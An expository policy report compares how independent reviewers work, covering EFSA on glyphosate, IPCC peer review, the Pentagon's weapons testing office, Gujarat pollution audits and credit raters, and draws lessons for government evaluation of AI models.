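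Two months later, a research institute in Kennedy's department released three papers before peer review. They link glyphosate to cancer, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) counters that they contain no new data and show little sign of a link. On December 5, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as split. Most regulators see no cancer hazard, and the remaining doubts concern people who spray glyphosate for a living more than people who eat food grown with it.

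### Who answers for the decision

EFSA does not decide whether farmers may use glyphosate, but campaigners attack its opinions because governments treat them as the decision. In July 2023 EFSA reported that it had found no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a chemical. The same assessment found a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of 23 proposed uses, and several gaps in the data. Supporters of renewal quoted the first finding far more than the others, much as ministers had once quoted Southwood selectively.

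No government dismissed EFSA's experts or stopped them from publishing, though glyphosate was at least as controversial in Europe as vaccines were in the United States. The separation helped protect them from this, because a minister who disliked EFSA's opinion could vote against renewal and had no need to change the panel.

Governments mostly preferred not to choose. Renewing glyphosate's approval needed the support of 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and two votes in autumn 2023 produced no such majority for or against. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, citing EFSA and ECHA. Germany, France and Italy abstained in the final vote, so their ministers never had to tell farmers or campaigners how much risk they considered acceptable.

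## The climate panel: peer review under political attack

EFSA's scientists write their opinions, and governments then vote on the chemical. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments also have a say in the part of the text that most people read. Two United Nations agencies set up the panel in 1988 to tell governments what researchers know about climate change, and it now has 195 member countries. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, unpaid scientists assess the published literature in three volumes on the physical science, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it.

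### How the panel writes a report

Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions and some newcomers, and must tell governments how far it succeeded. John Christy, a former lead author who believes the panel exists to eliminate fossil fuels, complained of "the overwhelming bias of those selected as authors" in Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump’s Treaty Withdrawals*. His complaint is hard to assess, because a fair sample of a field in which most people agree will look biased to someone who disagrees with them. But oil-exporting governments can nominate authors too, and critics who aren't chosen as authors can still take part.

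Any interested expert can sign up to comment on the first draft. The authors revise it, then send the second draft and a draft of the summary for policymakers to experts and governments at the same time. The authors must answer every comment on both drafts in writing. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write or review it, to check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. The panel keeps the drafts confidential until it finishes the report, then publishes them with all the comments and answers.

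The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, which it completed in 2023. The volume on physical science had 234 authors and received 74,849 comments on its two main drafts, or about 320 for each author to answer. The comments came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, so the governments of about three-quarters of the member countries did not comment. Many of the exchanges are mundane. In the published IPCC record, one reviewer asked what had happened to a section he had commented on earlier, and the authors replied that it was outside the chapter's scope and that they had passed the relevant material to another group.

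This workload has grown much faster than the author teams. Between the 2007 report and the latest one, the climate literature grew by more than 500% and the number of comments by more than 260%, according to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023). Authors who must answer hundreds of comments have little time for the few important ones.

Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until everyone agrees. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole, without negotiating the wording. The approval session is governments' last chance to influence a report, after electing the bureau, agreeing the outline and nominating authors. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, reports that delegates sometimes receive the final draft only an hour before a session begins.

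### The edited chapter of 1995

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the panel's second report. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought hard over whether people were already changing the climate. The governments settled on the sentence "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

Ben Santer, an American climate scientist, was the lead author of the chapter that supported that sentence. After the meeting he revised the chapter to answer late comments and match the summary. He cut a closing section, which no other chapter had, and several cautious statements, including one saying that no study had shown clear evidence linking the observed changes to greenhouse gases in particular.

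The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, accused the panel of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He had not worked on the report. Santer, joined by 40 other scientists, replied that he had followed the rules and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

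Santer was right about the science. The panel's later reports reached the same conclusion with growing confidence, and the 2021 report called human influence on the climate unequivocal. But the panel's rules let authors revise a chapter after review without saying who should check the changes, so the reviewers never saw the final text. Seitz could present ordinary editing as a conspiracy because nobody had published a list of the edits and the reasons for them.

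The panel revised its procedures in 1999 and introduced review editors. According to the IPCC (2024), apart from minor editing, authors may now change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. Santer could still have made many of the same cuts under this rule, but anyone could have looked up what he had cut.

### The replacement of Robert Watson

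Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at the World Bank, became the panel's chair in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001, two weeks after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" An environmental group obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in April 2002. That month the US government backed another candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson 76 votes to 49.

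ExxonMobil got the result it wanted, but its memo may not have decided the vote. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world, and India had nominated a serious candidate. The United States had one vote and needed dozens of other governments to agree, whereas Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could dismiss 17 vaccine advisers by himself.

The change of chair did not soften the panel's findings. Hundreds of authors write the reports, which the chair can't rewrite. Under Pachauri, the 2007 report concluded that people had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and the panel shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. A lobbyist who wants a different verdict would gain more from replacing the head of a small AI institute.

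### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The 2007 volume on the effects of warming contained a claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Four glaciologists later calculated that this would require them to lose ice about 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine interview with an Indian scientist. It may go back to a misreading of a Russian estimate for the year 2350.

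Peer review had partly worked. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. Another reviewer pointed out that it contradicted the next sentence, in which the glaciers still covered 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. A third pointed to research on growing glaciers. The authors left the passage almost unchanged, and the review editors did not make them fix it. More reviewers would not have helped much, because the authors had failed to act on the doubts already raised.

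Pachauri made things worse by dismissing as "voodoo science" a paper the Indian government published in November 2009, which questioned how fast the glaciers were retreating. Two months later the panel admitted that the 2035 date was poorly substantiated. The error was in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages and not in any summary. But it came to light just after someone had stolen and published climate scientists' emails, and opponents used both to attack the whole report.

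Outsiders could expose the mistake because the chapter cited its source and the panel had published the reviewers' comments. The same documents showed how careless the authors had been. An organisation that publishes its peer review should expect such embarrassment, but it is still better off than one whose errors nobody can trace.

### The 2010 review

In March 2010 the panel and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported at the end of August. It judged the process successful overall but wanted stronger management and more care with evidence. Its main recommendations were:

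- an executive committee, including people from outside the panel, to make decisions between the yearly meetings of governments
- a professional executive director, and a limit of one assessment for the director, the chair and other leaders
- a conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel had never had
- stronger review editors, and closer attention to the most important comments
- clearer rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed, on stating uncertainty and on correcting errors.

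The panel adopted much of this in 2011. Its conflict-of-interest policy covers authors and review editors as well as leaders. The policy does not count a strong opinion as a conflict, so a scientist who holds one may still serve if they do not stand to gain from it. A rule like that would have helped at the EPA and CAISI, where officials could treat a disliked affiliation as a conflict.

The panel also created a procedure that lets anyone report an error and requires the responsible scientists to investigate it and record the result. According to the IPCC (2022) progress report on the latest physical science volume, which runs to 2,392 pages, staff were correcting reported errors before printing and planned to publish later corrections in a spreadsheet alongside the volume. If such a procedure had existed in 2007, a glaciologist could have reported the 2035 date and been entitled to an answer.

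Governments were less willing to give up control of management. They created an executive committee but filled it with the panel's own leaders, and they did not appoint an executive director. They limited leaders' terms but allowed exceptions. According to the IPCC (2011), they also took up anonymous expert review at their November 2011 meeting in Kampala, but the published comments on the latest report still carry reviewers' names. Named reviewers are easier to hold to account, though a junior scientist may hesitate to criticise a powerful author in public.

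### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on limiting emissions. The authors had drafted charts that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Several developing countries objected. Governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and the charts could support demands that these countries do more. The summary was published without them.

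Delegates also cut much of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, published a letter in protest. He wrote that in some cases governments had insisted on changes for political rather than scientific reasons, and that the remaining text might better be called a summary *by* policymakers.

The charts and the full discussion stayed in the long report, where a determined reader could still find them. But most ministers and journalists read only the summary and had no way of knowing what was missing.

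Chapter authors at an approval session can resist changes that contradict their chapters, so governments find it much easier to delete a true statement than to insert a false one. The summaries are therefore usually accurate but sometimes omit sensitive subjects. In return, a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily call the findings foreign propaganda at the next climate summit. This helps when 195 countries have to negotiate from the same facts. An AI evaluator would gain far less from this arrangement. A developer or ministry allowed to delete sentences from a report on one model would start with those that buyers most needed to read.

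### The American withdrawal

On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the panel and 65 other international organisations. His administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and needed no formal announcement either way.

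The United States had in practice left almost a year earlier. In February 2025 the administration stopped its delegation from attending a meeting in China, and NASA ended the contract for a unit that supported one of the three working groups. The United States had given about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next largest donor (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026, *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*). It gave nothing in 2025. Carbon Brief calculated in its *Q&A* (2026) that the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions over the panel's history.

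The US administration nominated no authors for the next report, so American universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, whose members can nominate experts directly because they are observer organisations. Harvey and Schonhardt reported that these members nominated 282 people in 2025 and the panel chose 63. Charities have helped with travel costs. But far fewer federal scientists than usual put their names forward, and American delegates will probably not be there to argue over the summaries. A hostile government could keep its own officials away, but it could not keep out its country's scientists because no single government controlled nominations.

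Nobody has found a comparable way around the money problem. Carbon Brief reported that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed to agree on a budget and, for the sixth time, on when to publish the next report. Many rich countries, small islands and the poorest countries want all three volumes in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

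There are reasonable arguments for a slower schedule. The panel chose the authors only in August 2025, and the technical part of the 2028 review ends in June 2028 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*), which leaves them less than three years. A slower schedule would also give reviewers in poorer countries more time to comment. But an oil exporter might make the same arguments because it wants the review to go ahead without the report, and nobody can tell a country's motive from the arguments alone.

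Some governments then objected to budgets that seemed to favour a particular timetable. The panel decides by consensus, and its secretariat can't spend the money it already has without an agreed budget, so a few countries could threaten the whole assessment without disputing any findings. Berwyn (2026) reports in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that scientists writing the coming report warned about funding and the timetable in an open letter in November.

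In an online meeting that ended on December 4, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable again, to March. The panel presented this as a success in its press release. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the release "optimistic" and "misleading", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part.

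Trump has also attacked the findings, writing after the UN climate talks in November that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that this had not happened and that Trump was probably distorting other scientists' update of emissions scenarios. Peer review can't prevent such claims, but the panel's reports are public, so anyone can check that it has not withdrawn them.

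### Why AI evaluators can't copy the panel

The panel doesn't approve products, so no company has to delay a sale while the panel's authors answer comments. Its rules allow at least six weeks for expert review of the first draft and at least eight for the second. Either round would take longer than the 30 days of government access in Executive Order 14409. If an evaluator went through both rounds, the developer might replace the model before they were finished.

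The panel works mostly from published papers, so outsiders could trace the 2035 date to a magazine. An AI evaluator instead relies on its own tests of a model that may not be public, using attack methods it can't safely publish. A reviewer who sees only the written report can spot a contradiction in it but can't tell whether the staff ran the tests properly.

There are also few possible reviewers. If each reviewer had a 20% chance of noticing a particular mistake, independently of the others, ten reviewers would catch it 89% of the time, but two would catch it only 36%. In AI, many of the possible reviewers work for the developer or its rivals, which reduces the number further.

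Still, an evaluator could adopt the most useful parts of the panel's review without much extra work. Before issuing a verdict, it could give two or three outsiders a week with the draft and the raw test records, under a confidentiality agreement. Someone who did not write the report would check that the staff had acted on each serious comment, the step that failed in the glacier case. The evaluator would later publish the comments and answers, leaving out dangerous details. In an emergency, it could issue a provisional verdict first and hold the review afterwards.

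### Two international panels on AI

The panel's model suits the broader task of telling governments what researchers know about AI in general. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report for this purpose after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. Like the IPCC's authors, they summarise existing research and recommend no particular policy. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say, so government delegates cannot remove a chart.

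The second edition warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Such a general finding can help an evaluator defend its caution, though it can't establish whether a particular model is safe. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly in this field, and Bengio's team published two shorter updates between editions.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel's task is to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and its first summary was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

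The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against, but this did not stop the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. At the IPCC, by contrast, a single determined government can hold up a budget.

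## The Pentagon's independent weapons testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads a small team that checks whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them. US law forbids full production of a major weapon until Congress has received the director's report, so the report can delay a product, unlike the climate panel's reports. The office is the closest public precedent for a government AI evaluator whose report must come before a full release. It worked under much the same law for four decades before the Defense Secretary cut most of its staff in 2025.

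### Why Congress wanted its own tester

The armed services test their own weapons, and the officers who run a weapons program have good reason to want it in production. In Vietnam, American troops received the M16 rifle before it had been adequately tested, and it jammed in combat. In the early 1980s the Army ordered the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, although it had done badly in tests. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites both scandals as reasons for creating the Pentagon's independent testing office.

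The Pentagon opposed an independent testing office as another layer of bureaucracy, but the Senate backed it by 91 votes to 5 in 1983. The Reagan administration then left the director's post empty until 1985. By that August, the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that month, after tests overseen by the new office showed that it did little to protect troops from aircraft.

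### A report without a pass

Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, combat-style testing of a major weapon cannot start until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. After the tests, the director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The defense committees in Congress must receive that report before the Pentagon can make a final decision to go beyond "low-rate initial production", the early batches that a manufacturer builds while testing continues.

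The law requires a report but not a favourable one, so the Defense Secretary can approve full production of a weapon even after reading that it doesn't work. But the congressional committees that fund the weapon will have the same findings, because the director must send them the report in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary received it. The Secretary may attach comments but can't edit the text.

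The president appoints the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. By law, the president must make the choice without regard to political affiliation. The president can remove the director at any time but must give Congress the reasons. This requirement is weak protection against dismissal, but it is more than Collin Burns had at CAISI. The director may see any Pentagon record he or she considers necessary and can send observers to any operational test.

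The U.S. Code also keeps the manufacturer's employees out of these tests, unless they would do the same job in combat. A consultant who helped develop a weapon can't advise the director on testing it without a written waiver, which the Pentagon's inspector general must review. The funding rule is less protective. The money for each test comes out of the weapon's budget, so a program manager who is short of money has a reason to want fewer tests. But the director can refuse to approve a plan with too little money, and the director's office has a separate budget.

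The armed services may comment on the director's annual report, and the director must print their comments as an appendix. This is a modest form of peer review by people who know the weapons well but also want to buy them. The director sets the deadline for comments and can publish the report without them if the services miss it.

Congress has not always protected the office. In 1993 it deleted a sentence that had the director report to the Secretary personally, without anyone else's approval. A year later it restored most of that access by letting the director speak to the Secretary directly. In 2016 it set an end date for the office's annual report, then postponed the date twice and removed it in 2021. Defense Daily reported that, during one effort to speed up weapons buying, the House and Senate armed services committees targeted the office first when looking for people who could slow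 the process.

### Nearly a thousand F-35s

The F-35 fighter shows that an unfavourable report may do little to delay production. Lockheed Martin had been building it under low-rate contracts since 2007. Formal combat testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon hoped to approve full production about a year later.

In its annual report, published in January 2020, the testing office listed 873 unresolved deficiencies in the aircraft and called the accuracy of the gun on the Air Force's version unacceptable. Testers had traced part of the gun problem to misaligned mounts. Lockheed kept building the aircraft while the program worked on fixes.

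The remaining tests depended on a simulator because the military couldn't stage battles against advanced air defences with real aircraft. The law prohibits assessments based only on simulation but allows simulation alongside flight tests. The simulator was years late, so pilots did not finish the trials until September 2023. The director delivered the final report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full production on March 12. In its annual reports, the office still found that the aircraft broke down too often and took too long to repair.

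By then Lockheed had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s. In 2021 it delivered 142, close to the planned full rate of 156 a year. The rule had delayed the formal decision by more than four years but had barely limited production. A similar rule for AI would need a cap on early release. Otherwise, a developer could offer an untested model to millions of people as a preview.

The years of testing helped the program fix many faults and showed Congress what it was buying. But a fault that testers find after several hundred deliveries is expensive to repair, and by then members of Congress also have to consider jobs in their districts.

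### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge temporarily, which did not require a Senate vote.

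Accounts of the cut range from just over half the staff to about three-quarters. A defense official counted 94 people before the order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The civilian posts listed by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office may have regained some posts, though 45 is also the total that Hegseth had allowed for civilian and military staff combined.

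Salaries for about a hundred people total far less than $300 million, so most of the saving had to come from elsewhere. Hegseth ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research center whose staff did much of the office's analysis and kept its test data.

The Pentagon's case for the reorganization has some merit. The office partly repeats the work of each armed service's own testers, and a weapon that arrives two years late can also lead to deaths. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the services' testers answer to the people who want the weapon, so an independent office is meant to repeat some of their work. The reorganization also saves only about 0.02% a year of the $1.5 trillion defense budget that the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. The Army's spending on the Sergeant York equals about six years of those savings,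 without adjusting for inflation.

Critics also suspected that the cuts were retaliation. An October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited press reports that the Pentagon was punishing the testers for deciding to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. The Pentagon did not mention Golden Dome in its stated reasons for the cuts, and nobody has published proof of retaliation. Hegseth could have weakened this suspicion by releasing the internal review, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to support the cuts.

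### Fewer programs and thinner checks

The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. Even with fewer programs, the office went from about two per authorised civilian post to almost six after the staff cuts. Its staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, or kinds of weapon they knew too little about. They also couldn't use the research center's database for roughly two months.

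On August 5, 2025, the Pentagon told Warren that the oversight list contained 251 programs. Two days later, the testing office removed 94 of them from its website. The list showing the removals was dated July 31, five days before the Pentagon gave Warren the higher number. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the Army's new rifle lost its operational test oversight. The report comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long campaigned for the testing office.

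Hegseth also removed the senior civilians below the director. GAO found that they had given the office "more equal standing" with the generals and admirals who run weapons programs, and had kept it running between administrations. A junior official with the same legal right to see a general's test data can find it much harder to insist on seeing it.

The armed services can avoid the office altogether by using a faster buying route that Congress created for urgent or experimental weapons. In 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of these programs, but by February 2026 the office covered only 15 of about 110, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). GAO raised the concern that the services might be choosing this route to escape testing. It described a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented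 faults, but did not report a confirmed case of harm. Such harm would also be harder to find with fewer testers to document faults.

### Taking down 25 years of reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open the collection. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

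This argument is stronger than it would have been ten years ago, because an AI system can now read thousands of pages and find connections between minor faults that each seemed safe to publish. But foreign governments have had years to copy the old reports, so hiding them now mostly affects Americans. The files were also still on the same website on August 17 for anyone who had the addresses, and POGO posted its own copies.

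The argument is stronger for future reports, but the law already deals with it. The director can put sensitive findings in a classified report and must then give Congress a second version that anyone may read. In 2022 Congress barred any restriction on sharing that second version. POGO points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website, and argues that a general wish for better security can't override that law. Officials gave a similar reason when they told CAISI to stop publishing.

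### What Congress has done

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the GAO review in July 2025, less than two months after Hegseth's order (Bertuca, 2025, *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers*). In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress then required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties and to pay for outside research centers, but did not set a minimum number of staff.

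The law already entitled the director to "sufficient" staff, but this did not prevent the cuts. In its June 2026 report, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director needs more authority over staffing, and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programs.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions on August 12 and asked for answers within two weeks. Both are Democrats, and their party controls neither house, so they could not compel him to answer.

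The next defense bill, which is not yet law, may do more. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The reports disappeared just afterward. The June text listed by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, had a section on the testing office's deputy directors. The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), expands that section to cover the "availability of annual reports", so someone in the negotiations evidently noticed that the reports were gone.

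### Why a legislature is a useful reader

Hegseth could cut the office's staff with a memo, but he could not abolish the director's post, let a major weapon skip the required report or change the report's text on its way to Congress. The law sets those limits specifically enough for a committee to see at once when someone breaks them. It also calls for "sufficient" staff, but how many people that means is a matter of opinion. The law was fairly specific about public access too, but the Pentagon ran the website and did not need any committee's approval before it changed access.

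A duty to report to Congress has a clear advantage over publication because committees can read secrets. An official who says a finding is too dangerous to publish can't use that as a reason to keep it from members and staff with security clearances. Congress can also act on what it reads by withholding money or calling the Secretary to a hearing, which the public can't do. And an official can't quietly withdraw a report that is already in a committee's files.

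Members of Congress are not ideal readers, though. Those in the majority may not want to embarrass their own president, and many have constituents who build the weapon. Publication lets engineers, journalists and the minority party use a finding that the majority would rather ignore. Outside experts can also catch the testers' mistakes, which a busy committee is unlikely to do.

A similar rule for AI would let a developer release a model despite a bad report, but only after Congress had received the report. Congress would have less leverage than it has over weapons, because it does not fund most commercial AI models. To stop a release, it would have to pass a law or rely on an agency with the power to block it. The report would still make it hard for the developer or the government to claim later that nobody had warned them.

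## Paying the examiner: factory audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

Companies choose and pay most private examiners, and decide whether to hire them again. These examiners therefore depend much more on the companies they examine than government reviewers do, since a weapons maker can't choose which Pentagon office reviews its tests and a drug company can't take its fee to a second American regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors. They ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits with the state regulator in Gujarat, India.

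### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

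Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, since factories often paid much less than a proper audit cost. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories that stayed under the old system during the experiment paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. This happened even though audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review, and industry asked the court to scrap the audits because the board didn't act on them.

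### The experiment

The researchers studied all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. They put 233 under a new system, chosen at random, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
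- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

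Late in the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings did. The auditors were probably making numbers up, because if factories had aimed to stay just under the limit, both sets of readings would have bunched there.

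Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come from better auditors joining the experiment.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Water pollution alone was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For organic waste at factories whose water got no further treatment, a difference of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The overall difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to between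 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many still broke the law afterwards. These factories also had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the factory was less than 50% over.

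Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also couldn't rule out that auditors and the people checking them would start to collude after the two years.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all the changes together and there were too few factories to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but all the auditors under the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump. Higher pay probably did little by itself, because an auditor could take the higher fee and still make more money by continuing to invent readings. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees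 more than skipping it, and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor can gain future business worth R by shading a report (making it more favourable than the evidence supports). The auditor gets caught with probability p and then loses L, mostly in future work. On average, the auditor earns more by reporting honestly when p × L is greater than R. The figures below are invented and assume L is 500,000 rupees.

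| System | R | p | p × L | Money favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses the auditor, few rechecks | 60,000 | 2% | 10,000 | Shading |
| Random assignment only | 20,000 | 2% | 10,000 | Shading |
| Rechecks only | 60,000 | 10% | 50,000 | Shading |
| Random assignment and rechecks | 20,000 | 10% | 50,000 | Honesty |

Random assignment lowers R because the factory can't promise the auditor next year's contract, although it can still offer a bribe. Rechecking 20% of readings raises p to only 10% in this example, because the regulator won't punish every discrepancy. With other numbers, one change might be enough, but Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to work better together.

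The regulator largely controls L. In the first year of the experiment, nobody had set a penalty for inaccurate readings, so auditors had to guess what would happen if a recheck contradicted their readings. Higher pay also raises L, because an auditor who is struck off loses more income.

Gujarat adopted only part of the new system. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after a long wait for the court's approval. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still checking auditors' reports on paper and had not arranged for anyone to repeat the measurements. Gujarat is therefore in the second row of the table. Whether auditors there still gain by shading their reports depends on the real numbers, and the board can't easily find out without rechecks.

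India's national rules on environmental audits, issued in August 2025, are looser. Companies can hire their own auditors, or the authorities can assign them, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules allow for random assignment. They forbid other financial ties between auditor and company but leave the audit fee, the source of the trouble in Gujarat, to later guidelines.

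### Bond raters change customers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. At first investors paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. The change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easier for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid, according to an explanation cited by Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

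Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit quality.

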